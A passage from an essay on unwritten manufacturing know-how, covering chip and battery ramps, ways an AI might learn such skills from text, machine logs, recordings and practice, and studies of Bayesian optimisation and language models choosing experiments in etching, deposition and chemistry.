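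Samsung's yield reportedly rose from 20 to 60 percent, which by the simple formula means the average die went from about 1.6 fatal defects to about 0.5. But the 60 percent is for Bitcoin-mining chips, which are usually small, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. At the same defect density, halving a die's area would raise its yield from 20 to 45 percent even if Samsung had learned nothing. Samsung's process may well have improved, but probably by less than the two figures suggest.

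If TSMC had already solved similar problems, some of the answers Samsung needed were known in Taiwan, and Samsung had to find them again. It is unclear how many would have carried over, because the two companies use different films, machines and sequences of steps. An answer that worked in one process might have been only a good first guess in the other.

Tesla's dry electrodes are a similar case. Battery makers normally mix the active powder with a solvent, spread the slurry on metal foil and dry it in long ovens. Tesla wanted to press the powder onto the foil without solvent, which would eliminate the ovens and save much of the energy. In 2019 it bought Maxwell, which already made dry electrodes for another kind of energy storage device, and in September 2020 it announced its plans for the new cell. It made the negative electrode by the dry method first, and did not tell shareholders that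 it was making both electrodes that way until January 2026.

Tesla therefore owned the best available know-how from the beginning but still took more than five years to make the process work in a factory. The obvious explanation is that nobody had run it at that speed and width with battery materials, so nobody knew how the film would behave. Money, changing priorities and demand may also account for some of the time. Finishing was less urgent because Tesla could sell cells with one conventional electrode in the meantime.

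Older evidence is consistent with these cases. Hatch and Mowery found that engineering work drove the yields of young chip processes, as we would expect if improving a young process mainly requires finding answers. According to Lapré, they also found that introducing a new process disrupted learning on the existing ones, because engineers' limited attention went to the new process.

### How far the hypothesis holds

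The second half of the hypothesis, that undiscovered facts dominate first ramps, seems the better supported.

The evidence that missing facts hold up ramps has a selection problem, though. Only companies with deep experience try to put a leading chip process into production, so first ramps rarely happen without know-how. Delays in those ramps would therefore seem to come from missing facts even if know-how were just as necessary. A newcomer that tried to build a 2-nanometre process would presumably lack both, and would probably do worse than Samsung.

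Copied factories did well when experts came along, as in Arizona, and started late or failed when experts were missing. But a copied factory also needs facts specific to itself. Bohn and Lapré write that even when a company transfers knowledge from outside, it almost always has to adapt it to local conditions, and so has to experiment. No veteran could have warned Intel's copied fabs about the cooling hose. The second shift at the car plant had no such problem because it used the first shift's equipment as well as its process.

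The more of the original a copy keeps, the less there is to discover. A second shift keeps nearly everything. A new fab keeps the recipe and the machine models, but has a different building, water supply and staff. Northvolt kept mostly the general method. The Fogbank restart kept hardly anything except the records.

The difference in time between a first ramp and a copy gives a rough estimate of how long discovery takes. Suppose a first ramp takes three years and a copy with plenty of visiting experts takes one. The copy saved two years by using what people at the first factory had found out. The remaining year goes to training, adjusting machines and dealing with local surprises, and know-how can account for only part of it.

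This calculation is easy to misread, though, because those two years were not all spent on experiments. The people at the first factory were also getting good at running the process, and the visitors took that skill with them to the second. When a new process starts, a good deal of what people learned on the previous one still applies, but the rest of the know-how doesn't exist until someone has run the new machines for a while. It therefore can't be collected in advance by interviewing or recording staff.

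Nobody seems to have published data that would show what share of the problems in a ramp existing know-how could solve and what share need new experiments. That would take a log of every problem solved during a ramp, noting whether anyone at the company, a supplier or a rival already had the answer. Fabs keep something like a record of the problems and solutions, since their engineers test every change before adopting it, but they don't share it. The closest public equivalent is the tire-cord projects, which come from one factory that was no longer ramping.

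## How an AI could acquire unwritten know-how from data

An AI that knew what TSMC's visiting experts know could work at every new fab at once. It would first have to learn this from data, because it can't spend two years beside a veteran, which is the usual way to learn it.

If a skilled person could do a job using only one set of data, of any kind, then that data contains enough information for the job. For example, a crane driver can work from an office with camera pictures and a joystick, so the pictures contain the information the job needs, and a program that fails with the same pictures lacks skill. If a skilled person couldn't do the job from the data, a program still might, because programs sometimes find things in data that people can't. They can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do.

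### Text and video that already exist

Language models first learn to predict text. During training, the model gives a probability to each possible next word in a document, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word more likely. To predict what a machinist will write after "the bar started to chatter, so I", a model has to pick up something about what machinists do. Just as models learned grammar from text, they can absorb habits that nobody stated as a rule, provided enough people wrote sentences that reflect them.

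Factory work leaves fewer such traces than office work. Karvonen, who has worked in AI research and on prototype rocket parts, contrasts machinists with software engineers in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025). Software engineers rarely write down their reasoning, but their code and its revision history show in detail what they did. A machinist leaves a finished part, which doesn't show how he clamped it or what happened to earlier attempts.

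Karvonen asked leading models to plan how to make a small brass part on a milling machine and a lathe, which most machinists would consider a routine job. Most of the models misread the picture of the part, missing holes and flat surfaces or inventing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying most of the main features on about one attempt in four. Its plans then failed for physical reasons. It usually proposed clamping the part in a block, machining some features, and turning the block to reach the rest, but the block would cover the place that still needed a hole.

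It also ignored bending. The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, and machinists take special care from a ratio of about three. If a cutting tool pushes on the free end of a rod, the rod bends by an amount proportional to

L³ / d⁴

where L is the free length and d is the diameter. Textbooks advise taking many light cuts. Machinists with a good mentor may instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the tool always works right next to thick metal. A bar four times as thick bends 1/256 as much under the same push. Gemini never suggested this. The formula is in any engineering textbook, though, so a better reasoner could have worked out the trick without a mentor. Some unwritten know-how can be recovered that way, at no cost in data.

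*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, is the nearest thing to a retest on 2026 models. He gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and other models drawings of two parts, asked them to plan how to make each on a lathe, and scored each plan on 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. A plan usually needs a perfect score to work, because one wrong step ruins the ones after it. No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part.

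The models got some practical points right. Andy offered them a metal bar that was just long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres to hold it by, and every model avoided it each time. They usually put the steps in a sensible order. But they sometimes forgot to support the free end of the bar, though they had done so correctly in other plans. Asking them to check their own work didn't raise the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. The two tests used different parts and scoring, so comparing their results can't measure progress, and stronger models have come out since.

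Some of the gap may be easy to close. According to the news site gentic.news, a manufacturing benchmark called FORGE, published in April 2026, tested 18 models on pictures and 3D scans of industrial parts. The models' main weakness was a lack of precise knowledge of the field, and poor visual perception mattered less. Extra training on FORGE's own data improved the accuracy of one small model by up to 90.8 percent. That is a relative gain, which would raise a score of 30 percent to about 57, but it suggests that part of the problem was a lack of the right training examples.

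Someone still has to carry out a written plan by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the first group and 6.6 percent of the second completed the whole sequence of tasks (roughly four people against five). The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

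In the summer of 2025, text-trained models gave beginners at most modest help with work done by hand. Those models are now more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. The result also depended on the beginners, because a person who doesn't notice that the cells look wrong won't ask the model about it.

### Machine logs and the operators who correct the machines

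Factory machines record their settings and sensor readings, and many also record when an operator steps in to make a correction. Engineers can train a model to predict the correction from the readings. Once its predictions are good enough, the model can suggest corrections or make them.

The log records what the operator did, but usually not why. Suppose the lime-kiln operator cuts the fuel by 10 percent when the kiln sounds wrong and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The thermometer reads 900 degrees either way, so the log shows two different responses to the same reading. If the kiln sounds wrong half the time, a model that minimises its average squared error will learn to cut the fuel by 5 percent whenever the thermometer reads 900, which is wrong every time. A microphone would solve this if the operator is reacting to the sound. If he is reacting to a smell or a vibration, the engineers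 would need a different sensor, and he may not be able to tell them which.

A very good operator causes another problem, because his corrections hide the effect of the setting he adjusts. Suppose a film grows at a rate that drifts between 0.95 and 1.05 nanometres a second, and the operator always adjusts the time to get exactly 100 nanometres. The log would contain times from about 95 to 105 seconds and a thickness of 100 nanometres for every run. A model given only these two columns would find no effect of time on thickness. It could still learn to copy the operator if the log included the growth rate he was reacting to. To learn how time affects thickness, it would need some runs in which he got the time wrong.

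The best evidence that a model can spread people's unwritten habits comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, trained on past chats and information about which agents performed well, suggested replies during live chats. With it, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

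During software outages, agents who had already used the assistant still did better than they had before it was introduced. So the model had learned the veterans' habits, and the beginners had to some extent learned them from the model, without any veteran having to write a manual.

A support chat is an unusually complete record, because everything that passes between the agent and the customer is text. A lathe also leaves a log, though a less complete one. Andy suspects that hard drives in the world's machine shops hold an excellent training set of engineering drawings alongside the programs that cut the parts. Such a program lists every movement of the tool, but not how the machinist clamped the metal. If he saved over his earlier attempts, it also doesn't show which of them broke a tool.

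### Recordings of skilled hands

For work with the hands, people can record the movements themselves. A worker may wear cameras while doing the job, or drive a robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera pictures and the commands. Training a model on such recordings is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, engineers adjust the model to make this sum as small as possible:

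−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the recording contains at moment t, aₜ is what the expert did at that moment, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. Each moment adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Anything the expert sensed that isn't in oₜ can't help the model, however many hours of recording there are.

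Recordings of experts also contain few mistakes, so they give the model few examples of how to recover from one. If a robot has a 1 percent chance of error at each step and can't recover, it will finish a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power 100). Engineers usually address this by having a person supervise the robot and take over when it starts to go wrong, then adding the recorded correction to the training data.

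In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on what these recordings lack. An operator typically repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. The operator gets no force readings from the robot's wrists and no sense of touch, and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to between 1 and 3 centimetres. This is good enough for folding towels, but a machinist's fingertip can feel a step of about 25 micrometres, which a camera wouldn't show.

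Some companies record even less. According to Brooks, the robot makers Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

Imitation supplies skill that text doesn't. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested general language models on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose each arm movement themselves, they completed 0 to 5.5 percent of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The specialised model did better still on its own, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't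 do alone.

Agents can do better than those low figures. In the same month, one using the newer Claude Fable 5 and better general tools succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts at three tasks from the benchmark that Berman and colleagues had adapted. But these are all tabletop tasks, easier than most of what a maintenance technician does inside a vacuum chamber.

### Asking the experts

In the 1980s, companies paid "knowledge engineers" to interview experts and turn the answers into if-then rules for a computer. The interviews took so long, and the experts left out so much, that people in the field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

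A language model could be a better interviewer than a person. It costs little to run, so it could talk to every technician on every shift. It could also monitor the logs and ask about a change just after a technician makes it. "Why did you slow the pump down just now?" is much easier to answer than "How do you run a pump?" The answers go into the model's instructions or its training data. This suits know-how that is unwritten only because nobody asked about it, which is probably a large part of all unwritten know-how. An expert's guesses about where to start can also reduce the number of experiments a new process needs.

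Some experts can't explain what they know but can still judge. An interviewer could play the kiln operator pairs of recordings and ask which kiln sounds healthier. Engineers would then fit a score s to each recording so that

probability that he prefers A to B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If two recordings have equal scores, the predicted chance that the operator picks either one is 50 percent. If one scores a point higher, the chance that the operator picks it is about 73 percent. The operator doesn't have to describe the sound. Chatbot developers use much the same method to teach chatbots which answers people like.

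Interviews would not have turned up the Fogbank impurity, and experts can also be wrong about their own skill. When asked to explain a habit, people readily give a reason, which they may have just made up. So an interviewer needs to compare the answers with the logs. If a technician says he replaces a part when it looks worn, but the records show that he replaces it every Friday, the model should follow the records.

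### Practice on the equipment

AI systems are starting to get the chance to do a job themselves, as human apprentices eventually must. In August 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which connects large language models to equipment ranging from factory machines to microscopes (Fortune, 2026). The model acts, observes the result and adjusts. Engineers may store the outcome as notes the model reads next time, or use it to retrain the model.

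Models are becoming quicker at learning from attempts. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that most generations of Claude did about equally well at first, but the newer ones improved much more on later tries. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests with a robot dog. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not program the dog by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete the tasks. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish every task except moving a ball precisely. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because Anthropic left out the steps that needed a hand-held controller.

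Language models' slowness limits how directly they can practise. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, according to Berman and colleagues, and the models they tested could produce fewer than one every two seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models generated commands, which isn't possible with a real kiln. For now, it is more practical for the language model to write or supervise a faster program that controls the movement.

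Practice can fill many of the gaps in recordings. A robot with a force sensor can record the forces in its own attempts, including its mistakes. But practice uses up machines and materials. In his first years as a machinist, Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage and lost tens of thousands in revenue because he was slow. A single mistake on a large machine can cost hundreds of thousands. Some outcomes also appear too late to learn from, such as rot that develops years after waterproofing is badly applied.

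An AI can practice cheaply in an accurate simulator. Karvonen says that software can accurately simulate most of the cutting in this kind of machining, but that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

### The case that a capable enough AI would pick it up anyway

Some people who expect very fast industrial growth after human-level AI think that know-how won't be much of an obstacle. Their argument has four premises:

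1. An AI that could do every job a person can do from a computer would have to be good at acquiring tacit knowledge, because office jobs are full of it.
2. Running a machine takes the same abilities, such as judging where things are, predicting how they will move, reacting in time and learning from mistakes.
3. People already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery from a distance, so an AI doesn't need a human body, only suitable machinery to control.
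4. Any number of copies can have whatever one copy learns.

Such an AI could therefore learn to run a machine about as easily as a person can, passably within hours and skillfully within months. Copies made after that would not need training.

Whether an AI that can do all remote work can also operate machines depends largely on what counts as remote work. If driving a remote crane counts, the AI can do it by definition. If only the usual office jobs count, the argument also requires that office skills carry over to machines, and the evidence for that is mixed. Models that could write software and pass professional exams in 2025 still planned to drill through their own clamp, but later Claude models got much better at controlling robots without any special training for it.

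Brooks objects to this step. He argues that learning from enormous amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language only after engineers had found a good way to turn the raw material into data. Speech recognition borrowed its methods from telephone companies, which had spent decades learning how far they could compress a voice and still have it understood. If a person could understand the compressed call, the information was still there. Nobody has found a comparable way to turn touch into data. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025), and Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes Brooks on training by video: "Collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data." He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

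He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete for investment with humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Optimists reply that most jobs don't need anything like a human hand. People farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, through which they feel almost nothing. People with numbed fingertips are clumsier but can still pick up a full glass. A factory can also mount the tool directly on the machine, and automatic screwdrivers already detect a crossed thread from the turning force.

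Results so far slightly favour the optimists. In 2025 Holson listed household tasks he thought were beyond the robots of the time, such as turning a shirt sleeve the right way out. Within months the robotics company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using cameras and simple grippers, and Holson wrote a harder list.

Touch matters most where people work by feel in places they can't see, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel. People often do this when installing and repairing equipment, but rarely when running it. In a chip fab, machines move the wafers and engineers tune the recipes from a screen, so an AI could learn a good deal of that work without a sense of touch. But the Arizona fab and the Georgia battery plant both ran short of people to install equipment. Brooks's objection is therefore strongest for the know-how that was scarcest when companies copied a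 factory abroad.

Harry Collins would object to the premise that an AI could do all remote work. If some knowledge belongs to a community and only members can keep up with it, an AI could fail at ordinary office jobs too. The support agents are some evidence against this, because the model learned enough from chat logs about the conventions for a polite or reassuring reply to improve beginners' work. Collins could answer that the agents were still there to reject suggestions that would have sounded wrong. Factory conventions also change with the staff, so a model would have to keep learning at each site. That is less demanding than growing up in a society, and much of what it would need is in shift notes and messages.

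Humans have no equivalent to copying a trained model. If mastering a type of machine takes 3,000 hours, a company with 1,000 new technicians needs 3 million hours of learning, while an AI company needs 3,000. But individual machines have quirks, so each copy would still have to learn the particular machine it works on. Combining what a thousand copies learned on a thousand different machines is also much harder than copying one model. The straightforward way is to pool their recordings and train one model on all of them, which takes time and computing power.

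### Recordings nobody has made and skills nobody has

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of the kind of data a company already has, quality means better examples of the same skills, and coverage means examples of skills missing from that data. The paper's example of missing coverage is how to operate machines in a factory.

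Forethought thinks the missing data would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in a job wore head cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience. A fault that a technician sees once in ten years, and that a single apprentice might never see, would turn up about 33 times. If each worker were paid $10,000, the recordings would cost $10 million per occupation, which is little compared with the cost of a factory.

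The estimate depends on finding 1,000 people who do the same job, which is easy for welders. But if only a dozen technicians look after a certain kind of etching chamber, four months of recording gives four years of experience, and most rare faults won't appear. For such jobs, Forethought expects the AI to learn slowly by shadowing the person who does the work, as human apprentices do. The head cameras also wouldn't record touch, force or smell.

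Today's training methods would also need far more examples than this. Forethought assumes that AI systems will first improve AI research until they can learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. In response to the worry that such a method might not work outside a computer, it distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced programs that mastered both. The argument is reasonable, but it hasn't been tested on factory work. Forethought guesses that once such a method exists, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

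Forethought is less sure that companies will share their data. For many of them, that data is their main advantage over competitors, and AI vendors currently win customers by promising never to train on it. One solution is to train an AI on a company's records for that company's use only. TSMC might well accept those terms, but then only its own factories could use the AI, and a future startup like Northvolt would still lack know-how.

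All of this concerns data that nobody has collected yet. A company can film a technician who still works there, put a microphone on the kiln and add a force sensor to a robot's wrist. For Fogbank, the chance to collect such data had largely gone by 2000. No such data exists for a process that nobody has run, so if a new thin film dirties a chamber in a way no one has seen before, there is no expert to record.

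## How far better choices can reduce the number of experiments

If a new thin film contaminates a chamber in a way nobody has seen, an AI has to run experiments to find out why, as an engineer would, but it might need fewer. Researchers have begun to measure how much choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed, mostly using simulated processes or tables of existing results.

### Bayesian optimisation

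Bayesian optimisation is a common method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. A program fits a statistical model to all the results so far, then applies a rule called the acquisition function to the model to choose the next trial. Engineers run the trial, the program refits the model with the new result, and the loop repeats until the result is good enough or the money runs out.

The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. It gives a prediction for any recipe, with an uncertainty that is small near recipes engineers have already run and grows further away. Suppose an engineer wants a trench of a certain depth, and her best run so far missed by 11 nanometres. The model predicts the following for three untried recipes.

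| Recipe | Predicted miss | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Optimistic miss (two standard deviations lower) | Expected improvement on 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1.1 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |

If she went by the predictions alone, she would run A, which can't gain her much. One common rule, the lower confidence bound, picks B, which has the best optimistic figure. Another, expected improvement, calculates how much each trial would beat 11 on average, counting a worse result as zero, and also picks B.

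Suppose B then misses by only 7. The model also revises its prediction for recipes that resemble B. If it gives B and C a correlation of 0.8, its new prediction for C is

20 + 0.8 × (6/5) × (7 − 12) = 15.2

and the uncertainty for C falls from 6 to 3.6. Nobody measured the 0.8. It comes from the program's assumptions about how quickly results change as the settings change. Those assumptions are the program's prior knowledge, and an untrained program starts with hardly any.

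### The etching game

Lam Research, which makes etching machines, tested how much that lack of knowledge matters by turning process development into a game (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide that met targets for six measurements. They chose 11 settings, such as pressure, powers, gas flows and temperature, and a simulator returned the measurements and a picture of the hole's cross-section. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and the microscopy, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine.

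Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They progressed quickly at first, then slowed as they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Experience stopped helping near the end. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik says that even her senior engineers seemed to be "shooting in the dark" in the fine-tuning stage.

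Three Bayesian optimisation programs then played 100 games each. They started with no training and 32 random recipes, which cost at least $32,000 in wafers before a program chose any recipes itself. Only 13 of the 300 games beat the best engineer's $105,000. The program using a Gaussian process and the lower confidence bound won 11 of these, another won two, and the third won none. The researchers stopped the losing games at $105,000, except one that they let continue until it met the target at $739,000.

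The researchers then gave the programs the best engineer's results up to a certain point in the game, and a narrower range of settings to search. The engineer had no say after that. When the programs took over at the earliest of five points, they still lost to the engineer more often than they won. When the Gaussian process program took over at the third point, its median total cost was $52,000, including what the engineer had spent. The total rose again at the later points, so a graph of cost against the amount of expert data is V-shaped.

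If the engineer spends h before handing over, and the program then needs a(h) to finish, the total is

total cost = h + a(h)

Spending another dollar on the engineer's work lowers the total cost only if it saves the program more than a dollar. In an invented example, a program that inherits $10,000 of expert data might need $110,000 more, one that inherits $25,000 might need $25,000 more, and one that inherits $80,000 might need $15,000 more. The totals are $120,000, $50,000 and $95,000. When the program inherits too little data, it has little to guide its search. Beyond the lowest-cost point, the engineer is buying trials that add little information, mostly because they change only one or two settings at a time.

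The best moment for an engineer to hand over to the program depended on both, and Kanarik and colleagues could identify it only afterwards. But Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that handing over at any point in a fairly wide range still saved money.

### What the engineer's knowledge was worth

The game gives a rough measure of what the expert knew. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that a random recipe from the full range had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target, or about one in 33,000. In the narrower range the expert chose, the chance was 0.27 percent, or one in 370.

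We can express both figures in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the possibilities:

log₂(33,000) ≈ 15.0 bits and log₂(370) ≈ 8.5 bits

The expert's narrower range therefore supplied about 6.5 of the 15 bits. Kanarik and colleagues report only the percentages, and the bits are calculated separately from them. These figures are uncertain because the estimate of 0.003 percent rests on about one success in 35,000 random recipes. If the true chance were three times as high, the expert's range would have supplied about 5 of 13.5 bits.

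Fifteen bits is little information given how many recipes are possible. In the talk *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Gottscho, one of Kanarik's co-authors, puts the number at more than 100 trillion. If only one of them worked, finding it would take more than 46 bits. Far fewer are enough here because many different recipes make an acceptable hole.

The other 8.5 bits came from experiments, both the expert's early ones and the program's own. The program can't have run more than 26 recipes in a typical game, since 26 single-recipe batches would use up the whole $52,000. Random guessing in the same range would take about 370 recipes on average. The program did so much better because each run returned six measurements, which show how far a recipe missed and in which direction. A pass-or-fail result alone would have supplied only about 0.03 bits per trial, because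 nearly every recipe fails.

### What the game leaves out

Kanarik wanted to hold the competition on real wafers, until her boss suggested a simulator to avoid their noise and variability. The simulator's results varied by only about 2 nanometres, and its machine never drifted. (Noise makes it harder to tell which of two recipes is better, so real development takes more runs.)

The rules also listed every setting that mattered, which makes the game easier than real development for both engineers and programs. Real processes sometimes fail because of something unexpected, such as a cooling hose or a missing impurity.

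The programs had other disadvantages in the game. They used no physics or chemistry, and none of the cross-section pictures that the engineers could see. They also had to beat the best of six engineers, who may have been lucky as well as skilled. The 13 wins in 300 therefore show what an optimiser can do without knowledge of the field, and are weak evidence about one that can draw on the literature on plasma etching. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the method on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

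### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Language models are trained on much of what process engineers read, so they might supply the early guidance that the optimisers lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested this in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, using atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so extending the dose past a certain point adds no more film. The models had to find the shortest dose times that reach that point.

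OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, working with a simulated reactor, usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as people use in published studies of such processes on real reactors. An earlier Gaussian process method needed nearly ten times as many, although it was also tuning the pauses between the gases. On one process, o3 needed 21 experiments on average with no hints, and 13 when Yanguas-Gil added a sentence saying that the first gas probably had a low vapour pressure.

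The models did worse when the process didn't behave as expected. Yanguas-Gil added a side reaction that kept the film growing for as long as the gas flowed, so no dose time was long enough. Depending on how strong the side reaction was, o3 detected it in only three to six of ten attempts. In the attempts that missed it, o3 reasoned soundly from the data it had but had generally not tried the long doses that would have revealed the side reaction.

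*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of chemical reactions. Chemists had already run every combination in each set, so a computer could look up the result of any choice. Each method had 20 experiments to find the best conditions. The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal, but Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, which required a trade-off between two products.

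The settings in these sets were choices from a list, such as which solvent to use. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation when settings vary continuously, when there are several goals at once, or when the chemistry is unfamiliar. An etch recipe for a new film has mostly continuous settings and usually several goals, and its chemistry is often unfamiliar, so language models may have less of an advantage there.

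A newer test is less favourable to language models in general. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models seven search problems, including ones on proteins, catalysts and reactions. They ran three versions of each problem, one with the full chemical description, one with the names replaced by labels, and one with all the chemistry removed. Comparing the versions shows that the models' chemical knowledge contributed about one batch of experiments on average, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about two and a half batches. No model reliably beat the average statistical method.

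The models' prior knowledge was sometimes wrong. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 kept avoiding the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), even with the help of a statistical tool. They also overreacted to each new result. Although they mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, they kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried.

MacKnight and colleagues found the opposite, that language models explored more broadly than Bayesian optimisation. The two groups may disagree because they measured exploration differently. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a model used the options for each setting, while Akke and colleagues measured how far each choice was from earlier ones. A model that changed one setting per trial, taking each setting in turn, could use most of the options for every setting over 20 trials, which would count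 as broad exploration on the first measure. It could still count as narrow exploration on the second, because each choice would differ from the one before in only one setting.

The models began to explore again when Akke and colleagues hid the earlier results from them. This suggests that a language model should supply the starting beliefs and a statistical program should update them. The language model's advice also needs checking. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a study of software tuning with 24 trials per task, subject knowledge helped only when it was checked, and correction by human experts helped on seven of eight tasks. Another safeguard is LGBO, a method covered in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026). It consults a language model in every round and has a mathematical limit on how much harm the model's bad advice can do.

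A company can also get prior knowledge from its own data. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to predict an etching machine's results from its settings. They then trained a small second network to find the settings for a desired result, using the first network's predictions before adjusting it with results from the machine itself. They report reaching a target recipe in five iterations, far fewer than either Bayesian optimisation or human experts needed. The five don't include the runs that supplied the first network's training data. A maker of etching machines with years of records has already done those runs, but someone would have to do them for a new kind of film.

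### A laboratory that mostly runs itself

A self-driving laboratory connects an optimiser to machines that carry out the experiments. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the Japanese company NTT to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. It used sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target onto a wafer. Sputtering is cheap but had rarely produced good gallium oxide crystals. The optimiser chose the temperature, the power and the flows of argon and oxygen. After each run, an optical instrument measured the film's disorder in millielectronvolts (meV), where lower is better. People still loaded the wafers and carried the films to the instrument.

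The previous record for a sputtered film was 280 meV. After seven preliminary runs, the program chose the recipes itself and reached 182 meV at run 56 of 66. A repeat of the best recipe gave 184 meV.

Wakabayashi and colleagues then analysed the 66 runs to find a rule that a person could use. The effects of the four settings were mostly additive, but temperature and oxygen interacted, so the rule was to tune the settings one at a time and then vary temperature and oxygen together. A researcher who followed it without the optimiser reached 183 meV after 58 runs, matched the optimiser's 182 meV after 65, and got down to 163 meV after 85.

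The program and the person needed almost the same number of runs to reach 182, so the program's choices saved few experiments. The program did save time, taking about eight working days at seven or eight runs a day, while a person doing everything by hand at three runs a day would take about 22. Wakabayashi and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to the automation.

This comparison doesn't include an unaided human, because the researcher started with a rule that had taken 66 runs to find and nobody tried the same task without it. The researcher's final result was better, but it also came after more runs than the program had.

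The rule may be the more valuable product. The researcher learned from it which of the six possible pairs of settings to vary together, and nobody could have learned that by changing one setting at a time. It also applied to some extent beyond the original experiment, because the program's recipe gave good crystals on a different kind of wafer with no further tuning. Other parts of the analysis are less secure, since a model trained on the 66 runs explained only about 43 percent of the variation in runs it hadn't seen, and training on 215 runs raised this only to 65 percent.

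### The argument that a far smarter mind needs far fewer trials

These programs are much less capable than the AI that some people expect. The case that such an AI would need few experiments appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. It concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but holds that thinking can replace much of the testing:

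1. Past observations may already contain the answer.
2. A quicker test, or many cheap and unreliable ones, may do the job of a slow one.
3. One complicated experiment can test many things at once, if the reasoner can untangle the results.
4. A design that works whichever guess is right needs no test at all.

Atomic layer deposition shows how well the first of these can work. If a single reaction covers the surface and the second gas has plenty of time, the growth per cycle is

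growth = G × (1 − e^(−kt))

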